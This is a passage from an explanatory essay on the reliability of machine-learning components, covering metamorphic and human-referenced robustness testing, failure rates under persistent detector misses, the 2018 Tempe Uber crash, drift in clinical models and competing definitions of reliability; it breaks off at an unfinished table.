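Forecasting is an even better fit, because nobody can label the future. Suppose a model predicts next week's flow in a river from rainfall r and other conditions z. A hydrologist can't yet say what the flow will be, but she can raise the rainfall by a tenth, leave everything else alone and require that the predicted flow does not fall:

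f(1.1r, z) ≥ f(r, z)

Rushby had already named consistency as a likely minimum requirement for critical systems. By this he loosely meant that equivalent inputs should produce equivalent outputs. A metamorphic relation can express such a requirement when no one can tell whether a single output is correct on its own.

A relation that only requires a model to keep its answer when an image is altered can't detect consistent mistakes. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. ResNet50 classified only one of three photographs correctly. On six copies with altered brightness, it kept its original answer five times but was right only twice, so at least three of those five answers repeated a mistake. A model that answers "not a car" to every image would satisfy every relation of this type.

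The relation can also be wrong. A hydrologist might assume that warmer weather reduces a river's flow because more water evaporates. But in the mountains in spring, warmth melts snow and the flow rises, so a test based on her assumption would reject a correct forecast. In the taxonomy, this is a specification fault. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes screening candidate relations before anyone uses them, because a computer can carry out an alteration that makes no physical sense. Its main case study is a neural network that predicts how fluid flows round a cylinder. The method's verdicts include "pass", "fail", "inconclusive" and one for cases outside the relation's domain, which helps testers avoid blaming the model for a fault in their own rule.

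Even a sound metamorphic relation holds only up to a certain strength of alteration. If someone brightens a photograph of a car enough, the image turns white and the car disappears. Hu and colleagues criticise earlier metamorphic tests of image classifiers for including all possible strengths of an alteration instead of finding the range that leaves human judgment unaffected.

### What a person can still see

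Their own proposal uses people's decisions to find that range. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's either.

They first used a checklist of computer vision hazards to help choose which image changes to study. Two software libraries offered 50 ways of altering an image, and 45 corresponded to a hazard on the checklist. Of those, 31 could vary smoothly from slight to severe. They kept eight, each for a different entry on the checklist.

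Next they needed a measure of how much an image had changed. The setting in the software won't do, because brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see while brightening a pale one can hide it. They defined the visual change Δv between an original x and an altered copy x′ as follows:

- Δv = 0 if people cannot see the change, or if it improves the image
- Δv = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

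Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the copy is as good as the original and approaches 0 as the visible information disappears. A poster about the same work by Hu, Marsso and colleagues gives examples for frost. At a Δv of 0.005 the frost is minimal, at 0.71 the change is still reasonable, and at 0.96 people cannot recognise what is in the picture.

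About 2,000 people recruited online then took part in the experiment. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and had to choose between "car" and "not a car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. There were 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each of the eight changes, and five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers. All the photographs came from ImageNet. A smaller experiment used CIFAR-10, whose images have much lower resolution.

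Finally, they sorted the pairs by Δv and used a statistical test to find two limits. The first, t_c, is the visual change at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. The second, t_p, is the change at which people's answers stop matching those for the originals as often as they do when the alteration is barely visible. Hu and colleagues obtained these limits for recognising cars in ImageNet photographs:

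| Change to the photograph | Limit for accuracy (t_c) | Limit for keeping the same answer (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB colour change | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two limits for contrast are far apart. Answers began to change at 0.28, but accuracy held up until 0.77, presumably because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

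The limits appear in two requirements. Let m be the model's accuracy and s the share of altered images that get the same answer as their originals.

- Correctness-preservation: m(altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(originals)
- Prediction-preservation: s(altered images with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(barely altered images)

The second requirement needs no labels. It can also detect failures that the first misses, since a model may misclassify some cars in frosted images that it got right in the originals, get others right by luck, and end up with the same accuracy. But a model can meet both requirements and still be inaccurate. In the brightness example, ResNet50 satisfied correctness-preservation because it classified a third of the originals and a third of the copies correctly. Developers therefore still need an accuracy target for the originals.

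Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though the measured losses of accuracy could be small. Adding frost to ImageNet photographs reduced ResNet50's accuracy only from 99.57 to 99.07 per cent. Gaussian noise reduced it by 0.45 percentage points, but the standard deviation of that estimate was 0.61 points. To pass with a margin of error that wide, a model would have to be about one point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. ResNet50 already classified 99.53 per cent of the clean images correctly, so no improvement in the network could have let it pass. Testing in larger batches would narrow the margin.

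The evidence of failure was clearer on the low-resolution images, where changing the contrast reduced the worst model's accuracy from 99.36 to 91.33 per cent. The method also revealed a problem that an ordinary benchmark had missed. One classifier ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for keeping its answers the same.

Several kinds of failure can still go undetected. Although the slogan refers to each image, the formal requirements apply to averages, so missing one car in light frost violates neither requirement. The limits are also specific to one task and one type of image. For frost, t_c was 0.84 with the ImageNet photographs and 0.61 with the low-resolution ones. The tests also cover only the changes someone chose to simulate. Adding frost to pictures of people standing up does not test whether a detector can find someone lying in the road, the case SMIRK's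 developers left out.

### Where machines see better than people

One objection is that people are the wrong reference for a task that machines do better. In an early example from Rushby's report, expert judges tried to predict students' grades at the University of Oregon. Their predictions had an average validity of 0.37, where 1 is perfect. A formula that gave every piece of information equal weight scored 0.60, and the best possible formula of that type scored 0.69. Requiring the formula to agree with the judges would have made its predictions less accurate.

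The method of Hu and colleagues avoids most of this objection because people determine only the range of changes, not the required accuracy. Within that range, each model has to match its own accuracy on the original images. A model that is more accurate than people on clear photographs must be just as accurate on frosted ones within the range, and it is not penalised for also recognising cars through frost too heavy for people to do so.

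A machine that scores higher than people on clear photographs does not necessarily see better than they do in bad conditions. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares neural networks with people on 14 kinds of image corruption, ranging from the untouched original to complete distortion. Networks had already surpassed human accuracy on ImageNet, but people's advantage in robustness was larger than earlier tests had suggested. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since.

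The objection is stronger when a machine relies on details that people can't see. Suppose a network detects a disease from a texture in a scan that is too fine for any doctor to notice. A slight blur could erase the texture without changing the doctor's opinion. Correctness-preservation would then require the network to stay as accurate as before, even though the information it relied on is gone. Engineers would do better to measure how much blur the scanner produces and set the range from that. Human tolerance is a sensible reference for recognising cars, because people are good at it and the task rarely depends on details they can't see.

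### From a requirement to a safety argument

Passing a frost test doesn't show that a car is safe, so engineers have to connect the test result to the vehicle's safety through a safety argument. This is a structured justification for the claim that a system is safe to operate in a defined setting. One established method for learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), whose six stages run in parallel with the component's development. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness.

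Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, think that AMLAS does not deal sufficiently with changes in the environment, such as frost or dimmer light. They propose an extension, AMLAS-r, which requires developers to argue before deployment that the component is reliable and to present this alongside the safety argument for the whole system. By "reliable" they mean that the component's performance stays "reasonably unaffected" by potential changes in the environment. This is narrower than continuity of correct service, since a component that missed pedestrians at random in all weathers could satisfy it. But it does cover changes in the weather, which are among the more likely reasons for correct service to stop.

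The human limits offer one way to make "reasonably" exact. Engineers might begin an argument about frost with the hazard that frost on the windscreen causes the camera system to miss a car. They would then claim that frost up to a Δv of 0.84 does not reduce the component's accuracy, with the test results as evidence. They would also have to justify assuming that artificial frost resembles real frost and that the car will slow down or stop when the frost is heavier than the limit.

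Those extra reasons carry much of the weight. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) explains why with a formula from requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

Here R is what people want from the system, S is the specification of what the machine must do, and D is a set of assumptions about the world. D and S together must guarantee R. If an assumption in D is false, a self-driving car can meet its specification and still hit someone. With a learned component, some of these assumptions are only implicit in the training data. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend building causal models of the environment and the system so that engineers can argue more rigorously that their safety requirements are complete and consistent.

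Other recent work helps teams write down more of what they already know. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) describes PerSpecML, which takes a team through 60 concerns, grouped under system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. Lewis and colleagues list 30 properties that developers can test on the component itself, and they want developers to derive the requirements from the system that the component will join. For example, the finished product may need to share a computer with other programs without slowing them down. Developers can't test this on the component alone, but it limits how much memory and time the component may use. These lists are most useful for what Rushby called service requirements, which are easy to forget when everyone is focused on accuracy, but they don't help anyone define what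 counts as a pedestrian.

A safety argument can also become outdated after release. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) relies on the safety standard UL 4600, under which an argument is valid only if valid evidence supports every claim. The paper proposes updating the confidence in the argument while the system is running. If a fleet of cars encountered a pattern of frost that the tests had not included, its engineers would have reason to trust the frost claim less, even if no car had yet missed anything.

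## From single predictions to a period of service

Two pedestrian detectors can make the same number of mistakes in an hour and still differ greatly in how long they run without failing. Accuracy is the proportion of outputs that are correct, so it does not depend on their order, but continuity does. If a detector misses one image in a hundred and the misses are evenly spread, the rest of the car always has a recent detection to use. If the misses all come together, the car cannot detect pedestrians for 36 seconds in every hour.

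### Reliability over an interval

De Florio (2000), in *A Fault-Tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications*, a thesis that uses Laprie's vocabulary, attaches a starting condition to the probability that a system works throughout an interval:

R(t₀, t) = P(correct service throughout [t₀, t], given correct service at t₀)

The condition is needed because a system that is already down at t₀ has no correct service to continue. Engineers usually take t₀ as the present and write R(t), which starts at 1 and can only fall, since a longer interval gives a system more chances to fail.

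The failure rate λ is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. For a system that has worked until time t, the chance of failing in the next short interval Δt is about λ(t)Δt. Among a large number of identical systems, R(t) is the share still working at time t, so it shrinks according to

dR/dt = −λ(t)R(t)

If the failure rate λ is constant, the solution is R(t) = exp(−λt), which De Florio calls the exponential failure law. The mean time to failure is the area under R(t), which in this case equals 1/λ.

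A machine that fails on average once in 1,000 hours therefore has a 99.2 per cent chance of getting through an eight-hour shift, but only a 37 per cent chance, or exp(−1), of reaching 1,000 hours. Under this law, nearly two machines in three fail before the mean time to failure, which is easily mistaken for a promised lifetime.

A constant failure rate also implies that age makes no difference, so after 5,000 hours of work the machine is as likely to survive the next shift as a new one. De Florio associates this assumption with the "useful life period" of electronic equipment, and it also appears in work on AI agents, with task length in place of operating time. A learned component does not wear out, but its failure rate can still vary as its inputs change.

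Clock time is a poor measure for a system that acts only when something calls on it. An emergency brake may do nothing for months, and a spam filter has work only when mail arrives. For these systems, engineers count demands instead of hours. If each demand fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of serving n demands without a failure is

R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn) for small p

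With p = 0.001, the system has a 90 per cent chance of handling 100 demands without failure and a 37 per cent chance of handling 1,000. Showing by testing that p is that small is a separate problem. The assumption that failures are independent also needs care with learned components. For example, a spam filter that deletes Monday's edition of a newsletter will probably delete Tuesday's as well.

### The same accuracy, two failure rates

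A detector that watches the road continuously needs a rule for which pattern of mispredictions counts as a failure. In an automated car, a program called a tracker usually links the detections in successive frames (single images from the video) into a record of each object, and it can keep that record for a while after detections stop. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car that has stopped in the road ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses a looser rule and counts an error as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 frames. At 30 frames a second, 15 frames cover the half-second that the paper takes as the critical reaction time.

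Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second, one relevant object is always in view, and the detector misses it in 1 per cent of frames. Ten misses in a row count as a failure. An hour contains 36,000 frames, so the detector misses the object in 360 of them.

If the misses are independent, the chance that ten particular frames are all misses is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. A run of ten can start at almost any of the 36,000 frames in an hour, so the expected number of failures per hour is 36,000 × 10⁻²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The mean time to failure would be about 300 billion years. *Target Tracking* (2024) uses the same reasoning for runs of successful detections by car radar. It gives the expected number of runs of length v in T steps as (T − v + 1)Pᵛ, where P is the chance of a detection.

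Now suppose each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9. A miss is then the last of its run with probability 0.1, and every run has one last miss, so 360 misses make up 36 runs. A run reaches ten if nine more misses follow the first, which happens with probability 0.9⁹, or 0.387. The expected number of failures is 36 × 0.387, or about 14 an hour, and the mean time to failure is a little over four minutes.

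The accuracy is still 99 per cent because new runs of misses are rare. Each of the 36 runs follows one of the 35,640 frames in which the detector succeeds, so a success is followed by a miss only about once in 1,000 times. After a success, this detector is therefore about ten times less likely to miss the next frame than the one with independent misses.

| | Independent misses | A miss follows a miss with probability 0.9 |
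|---|---|---|
| Missed frames per hour | 360 | 360 |
| Runs of misses per hour | 356 | 36 |
| Average length of a run | 1.01 frames | 10 frames |
| Runs of at least five per hour | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 24 |
| Runs of at least ten per hour | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 14 |

The last two rows show how assuming independence can mislead a designer. Under that assumption, building a tracker that tolerates nine misses instead of four makes the calculated failure rate ten billion times smaller. If misses persist, the same change reduces the rate by less than half.

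It is more realistic to assume that detector failures persist than that they are independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that errors at neighbouring moments are highly correlated, because a detector tends to repeat a mistake when it detects the same object in nearly identical surroundings. In their example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a detector lost a car for three time steps and then found it again. The likely reasons were the car's distance and its black surface, which absorbs laser light. A tracker that assumed 5 per cent of detections fail independently would have put the probability that the car still existed at 0.11 after the third miss. A model that let failures persist gave 0.875, which makes the tracker more likely to match the next detection to the same car.

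Much longer gaps occur in recorded driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a vehicle directly ahead that went undetected for 38 frames. Even a detector that missed half of all frames at random would miss every frame in only about one of every 275 billion 38-frame sequences.

How long misses persist depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) considers a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of oncoming traffic, gets the traffic's speed wrong and turns left in front of it. The hazard is a sequence of errors, but the component works on one frame at a time, so engineers need a formula linking the probability of an error in one frame to the probability of a hazardous sequence. That formula has to change with the conditions, because falling rain may disturb each frame separately, while a surface that reflects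 badly can cause errors in several consecutive frames.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect on Apollo, a complete open-source driving system. They replaced its perception part with a program that read the true positions from a simulator and hid the vehicle ahead some of the time. The vehicle switched between visible and hidden according to a two-state random process like the one in the second calculation, and they varied both the share of time it was visible and the average length of the gaps. Collisions became less common as the share rose to about 75 per cent, but did not decrease further above that. The length of the gaps mattered much more. Even when the vehicle ahead was visible for only a small share of the time, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

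An interruption in detection can cause a collision even if it lasts well under a second. In simulated motorway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that gaps of more than 0.4 seconds in detecting the vehicle ahead led to collisions in 27.3 per cent of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle was detected again, because the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

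### Frames, objects, journeys and patients

The failure rate of the detector with persistent misses can be given per object or per journey as well as per hour. If each object stays in view for five seconds, or 50 frames, a run of ten misses can begin at the first frame, with probability 0.01, or at any of the next 40, with probability 0.001 each. Multiplying the total of 0.05 by 0.387, the probability that a miss continues for nine more frames, gives a failure probability of about 2 per cent per object. For a half-hour journey with something always in view, the probability of no failure is R(t) = exp(−14 × 0.5), or about 0.1 per cent. The same detector therefore fails on 1 per cent of frames, about 2 per cent of objects and about 99.9 per cent of journeys.

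All three figures are correct, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the first. But a passenger needs the car to complete a journey, so the journey is the better unit for a claim about continuity. The frame is still useful to the team that trains the detector, since they can compare the output for each frame with a label.

Losing an object also does not always lead to a crash. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) converts perception errors into failures of the whole vehicle by weighting them with the probability of a potentially dangerous traffic situation, calculated separately for each speed range. If a car were in such a situation 1 per cent of the time, the 14 failures an hour would become 0.14, or one every seven hours. This conversion assumes that errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than in harmless ones. The paper assumes that misses do not depend on speed, but notes that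 this may not hold entirely in practice. Whether an error causes a failure also depends on what else the car can do. For the vehicle that went undetected for 38 frames, the braking needed reached the top of the scale, but a gentle lane change would have been enough.

Persistent errors can also improve the figures. A hospital model might assess every patient once an hour and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of assessments. A five-day stay includes 120 assessments. If the false alarms are independent, 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 per cent, of patients will have at least one. If the model instead misjudges the same few patients every hour, only 1 per cent of patients are affected, though for them the service is wrong from admission to discharge. Clustering reduces the number of affected stays because a single false alarm is enough to affect one, whereas it increased the detector's failures because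 the detector failed only after ten misses in a row.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline from the system's data.

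The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal typical of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system predicted its path again without using the tracking history.

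The woman was walking across the road from the left. Radar detected her first, and all the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and standing still |
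| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system did not predict that she would be in the car's path. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. The system entered "action suppression", a one-second delay that Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

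Per-frame accuracy does not usefully describe this failure. The system would score close to perfect on detection, because it tracked the pedestrian from the first detection until the crash, but zero on classification, because it never classified her as a pedestrian. Neither score would change if the same labels came in a different order, but the order mattered because the system discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways each time it switched labels. If it had called her a bicycle throughout, it would have been just as wrong in every frame but would have had several seconds of her positions to work from. It might still have got her path wrong. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and even when a label lasted long enough to build some history, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane.

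Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced this kind of failure in their simulator. The driving system detected a jaywalking pedestrian perfectly in every frame, but they made it lose track of her at random, so that it could mistake her for a new obstacle. As the chance of losing track approached one half, the system could not estimate her speed and did not brake. Frequent short gaps had been easier to handle than occasional long ones when the car was following another vehicle, but frequent interruptions were dangerous when a pedestrian was crossing, because the system needed to estimate her movement as well as her position.

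The perception errors were only part of the cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment among several contributing factors. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

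The failure rate in this record also depends on the unit chosen. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so the rate per trip looks very low with one death. But the most important trips are those in which somebody crossed in front of the car away from a crosswalk. A count for the NTSB found only 66 pedestrians along that stretch in a day, and a nearby musical event had probably inflated the number. The failure rate per encounter may therefore have been high even with only one death in 50,000 trips.

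### A changing failure rate with an unchanged model

A model's parameters can stay fixed while its failure rate rises and falls. If w_c(t) is the share of operating time that the model spends in condition c, such as darkness or rain, and λ_c is the failure rate in that condition, the overall rate is

λ(t) = Σ w_c(t) λ_c

Imagine a delivery robot that fails once in 1,000 hours by day and once in 50 hours at night. In June it does a tenth of its work in the dark, so its failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029 an hour. In December it does half its work in the dark, and the rate is 0.0105. Its chance of completing 100 hours without a failure has fallen from 75 to 35 per cent, although nobody has touched the robot. A second kind of distribution shift changes λ_c itself, as when the right answer to the same input changes. In either case, the exponential law becomes

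R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

and the answer depends on the date at which the interval starts. A single mean time to failure, averaged over the year, would be too pessimistic for June and too optimistic for December.

Medicine has some of the best measurements of this decay, because hospitals use a model for years and record what happens to the patients. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. It excluded systems that were retrained or given new decision thresholds, so deliberate changes to a model could not explain the results. None of the four kept the performance it had shown in validation, the testing before deployment. Calibration consistently drifted, often before any detectable change in how well the model separated patients who would have the outcome from those who would not. The decline was more strongly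 associated with changes in hospital routine, such as data arriving late or not at all, than with changes in the patients. The study was observational, so it can't show that the changes in routine caused the decline, but it suggests that checking for changes in the patients is not enough.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) measured how much performance suicide-risk models lose with age by comparing old models with "newborn" ones trained in the same year as the patient data. It used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. With two of the methods, models eight years older than the data lost more than 17 per cent of their AUC. With the paper's own method, the average loss was 2.57 per cent over two years and 7.65 per cent over eight. Another method lost only 5.16 per cent over eight years, but mainly because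 its newborn models performed worse to begin with. Their lowest AUC was 0.721, compared with 0.833 for the newborn models of the paper's method.

The decline also occurs in large deployments. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time, while a smaller share of its positive predictions were correct. But not every model degrades. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The paper warns against reading this figure as the proportion of pathology tools that will degrade.

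To get a failure rate from these measurements, a hospital would first have to decide how bad a prediction, or a month of predictions, must be to count as incorrect service. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) comes close to this when it recommends tracking calibration error over time and reporting how long each unstable period lasted and how severe it was. A hospital could use this record, in effect a log of outages, to estimate how long correct service usually continues.

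The log is hard to keep up to date because the start of an outage often becomes clear only in retrospect. If a model predicts death within a year, nobody can fully check today's predictions for twelve months. Kopanitsa found that missing inputs and late data gave earlier warnings than the outcomes did. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) adds that clinicians often check average performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so a short period of bad service could begin and end between two checks.

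### When the model does change

Updating a model can end an outage or start one. *From model failure to system harm* cites a long-running study of models that predict acute kidney injury, in which the drift varied and updating could improve performance. But OpenAI's GPT-4o update started an outage that ended only when the company restored the old version. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a rollback plan for every update, and treats retraining as an option once the cause of a problem is known, not as an automatic response to every shift. For example, if a new scanner has made the images darker, correcting the scanner may be safer than retraining the model on darker images.

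An update can also improve accuracy but reduce continuity. Suppose the old version of a detector misses 1 per cent of frames, and each miss is followed by another half the time. By the same calculation as before, it has 360 × 0.5 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.35, runs of ten misses an hour. A new version misses only 0.5 per cent of frames, but the remaining misses are hard cases, and each is followed by another with probability 0.9. It has 180 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 7, such runs an hour. The update halves the number of misses but makes failures about twenty times as frequent. A team that compared the versions only on shuffled test images would see only the lower miss rate and release the new version.

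After the Tempe crash, Uber modified its software so that an object kept its tracking history when its classification changed. A wrong label would no longer erase the evidence of where a person was heading, although this would not make any single classification more accurate.

Failures and operating hours also need to be counted separately for each version of a model. If a hospital replaces its model in March and counts failures for the whole year together, the resulting rate is a mix of both versions rather than the failure rate of either. *From model failure to system harm* reports that records of software versions and of incidents after release are incompletely linked for medical devices, so in practice it may be impossible to separate the failures by version.

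## Reliability as a qualitative attribute of a vital performance indicator

A hospital must decide what to record before it can keep separate failure records for each version of a model. It could log missed diagnoses, false alarms or minutes offline, and each would give a different picture of the same model. One definition of reliability in machine learning research leaves this choice open. Akram, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *StaDRe and StaDRo*, report that Bosnić and Kononenko (2009) define the reliability of a machine learning system by any qualitative attribute related to a "vital performance indicator" of that system. The examples are accuracy or inaccuracy, availability, downtime rate and responsiveness.

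A vital performance indicator is a measure on which a system's usefulness or safety depends. If reliability is a qualitative attribute of such an indicator, someone could call a translation program reliable because it is rarely wrong, rarely offline or quick to answer. In the 2004 taxonomy, wrong answers and late answers are both failures, and the program's reliability depends on how long it runs without either.

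### Where the definition came from

The 2009 paper surveys ways to estimate how far people can trust a single prediction and summarises the terms that researchers in this and related fields often use. The definition may therefore describe existing usage rather than propose a new meaning.

Bosnić's doctoral thesis from Ljubljana, *Ocenjevanje zanesljivosti posameznih napovedi z analizo občutljivosti regresijskih modelov* (2007), shows how varied that usage was. Bosnić describes reliability in general as the ability of a person or system to function in both ordinary and adverse or unexpected circumstances. Software engineers use the word mainly for robustness and resistance to faults, and statisticians for the consistency of a set of measurements. In machine learning it refers mainly to accuracy, although Bosnić notes that accuracy is only one aspect of reliability. A definition that accepts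 "any" attribute covers all of these meanings.

In the same thesis, Bosnić complains that definitions of reliability are useless in practice because they describe it as a qualitative property. He wanted a quantitative definition, or at least a method of measurement. Two years later he co-wrote the source of a qualitative definition, which is odd, but less so if that definition was a glossary entry.

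The engineering origin of the phrase "vital performance indicator" is uncertain. The thesis and a later paper, *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions* (Bosnić and Kononenko, 2010), both cite a 1991 work by Crowder and colleagues when they introduce the reliability of single predictions, but these citations don't show that the phrase comes from that work. "Vital" probably just means "important" here. In railway signalling it describes a function whose failure can endanger people, but downtime and responsiveness also matter to an online shop.

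"Qualitative" is harder to explain, because all the examples are measured in numbers. The thesis offers a possible reason, arguing that many sources of unreliability, such as noise in the data or the way a model generalises from its examples, can't be measured directly. The 2010 paper likewise refers to resistance to noise and the avoidance of overfitting (learning the training examples so closely that the model does badly on new ones) as aspects that people can describe qualitatively. On this reading, the attribute is a quality such as resistance to noise, and the indicator is a number that measures it indirectly. But Akram and colleagues don't make this distinction when they present accuracy and downtime as examples of the definition.

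### Joining it to continuity of correct service

Akram and colleagues define reliability first as continuity of correct service, which engineers of classical systems usually measure by the mean time between failures, and then, for machine learning, in terms of a vital performance indicator. They conclude that for systems driven by a model, "continuity of correct service, or ML performance evaluation" should cover the correctness of the model's response as well as the provision of the service.

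They are right to include the response, as Cloudflare's zero scores showed, but the 2004 taxonomy already includes it, so this is more of a reminder than an extension.

The "or" is a problem because a performance evaluation usually produces an average, and the two pedestrian detectors had the same average accuracy but very different failure rates. To assess continuity from performance data, evaluators have to record when the performance was good enough and when it was not.

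Akram and colleagues come close to doing this in an experiment on share prices, although they present it as a test of robustness. They trained neural networks to predict the next day's closing price for several companies, leaving out companies whose data showed no shift between training and validation. They divided the validation data into 70-day stretches and measured the root mean square error (RMSE) of the predictions in each. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. They also measured how far the prices in each stretch differed from the training prices, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the area between two curves, one for each set of prices, that show what share of the prices lies below any given value.

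The error tended to grow with the distance, so they fitted a curve to the two measurements. For any limit on the error, the curve gives a corresponding distance d_limit. If X is the training data, X* is a new stretch and f is the Wasserstein distance, the model counts as robust on the new stretch when

f(X, X*) / d_limit ≤ 1

The test can therefore detect poor performance before anyone knows the right answers. For Google and JP Morgan shares, its results matched the measured errors in all 24 stretches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Akram and colleagues appear to have fitted the curves to the same stretches.

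### Why the limit and the period matter

The measured errors for JP Morgan show how much a statement about continuity depends on the error limit. Akram and colleagues set this limit at 8.5 without explaining why. The table compares it with a stricter limit of 5.

| Days of validation data | Error (RMSE) | Service with a limit of 8.5 | Service with a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 420 | 2.2 to 3.3 | Correct | Correct |
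| 421 to 490 | 7.2 | Correct | Incorrect |
| 491 to 630 | 2.4 to 4.1 | Correct | Correct |
| 631 to 700 | 5.1 | Correct | Incorrect |
| 701 to 910 | 10.4 to 14.8 | Incorrect | Incorrect |

With an error limit of 8.5, the model gives 700 days of uninterrupted correct service. With a limit of 5, it fails after 420 days, recovers 70 days later and fails again after another 140 days. If a definition of reliability names only an indicator and sets no limit, the error rises and falls but there is no failure event, so users cannot calculate a failure rate or a mean time to failure.

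The indicator's value also depends on the period it covers. Over all 910 days, the error is about 6.7, within the limit of 8.5. A supplier who reported only this figure could truthfully claim to have met the requirement, even though the service had been unacceptable for the last 210 days. The definition doesn't specify a period, so the supplier could choose whichever one gave the best result.

Testers of machine learning models are used to having no clear failure event. One practitioner surveyed by Lewis and colleagues observed that an ordinary software test either passes or fails, whereas testing a model often involves looking at a distribution of results.

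### The Epic sepsis model

The size of the error is an obvious indicator for a share-price forecast, but choosing an indicator is harder for a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Citing two publications from 2021, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) report in *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* that the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary algorithm that numerous hospitals adopted, missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for "only 18%" of admissions.

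I think 18 per cent of admissions was a lot for what the alerts achieved, although the word "only" suggests that the model should have raised more. A random 18 per cent of admissions would on average include 18 per cent of the patients with sepsis, whereas the model found 33 per cent. Assuming that both figures describe the same admissions, a patient with an alert was 0.33/0.18, or about 1.8, times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

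The number of false alarms depends on how common sepsis is. In a hospital with 1,000 admissions a month, 70 of them with sepsis, a model with the reported rates would raise alerts for 180 patients, of whom about 23 would have sepsis and 157 would not. It would miss the other 47 patients with sepsis. Staff would have to check about eight patients with alerts for every case they found.

Suppose also that the software is online 99.9 per cent of the time and produces each score within a second. Any of the following could be the vital performance indicator.

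| Indicator | Result | Verdict |
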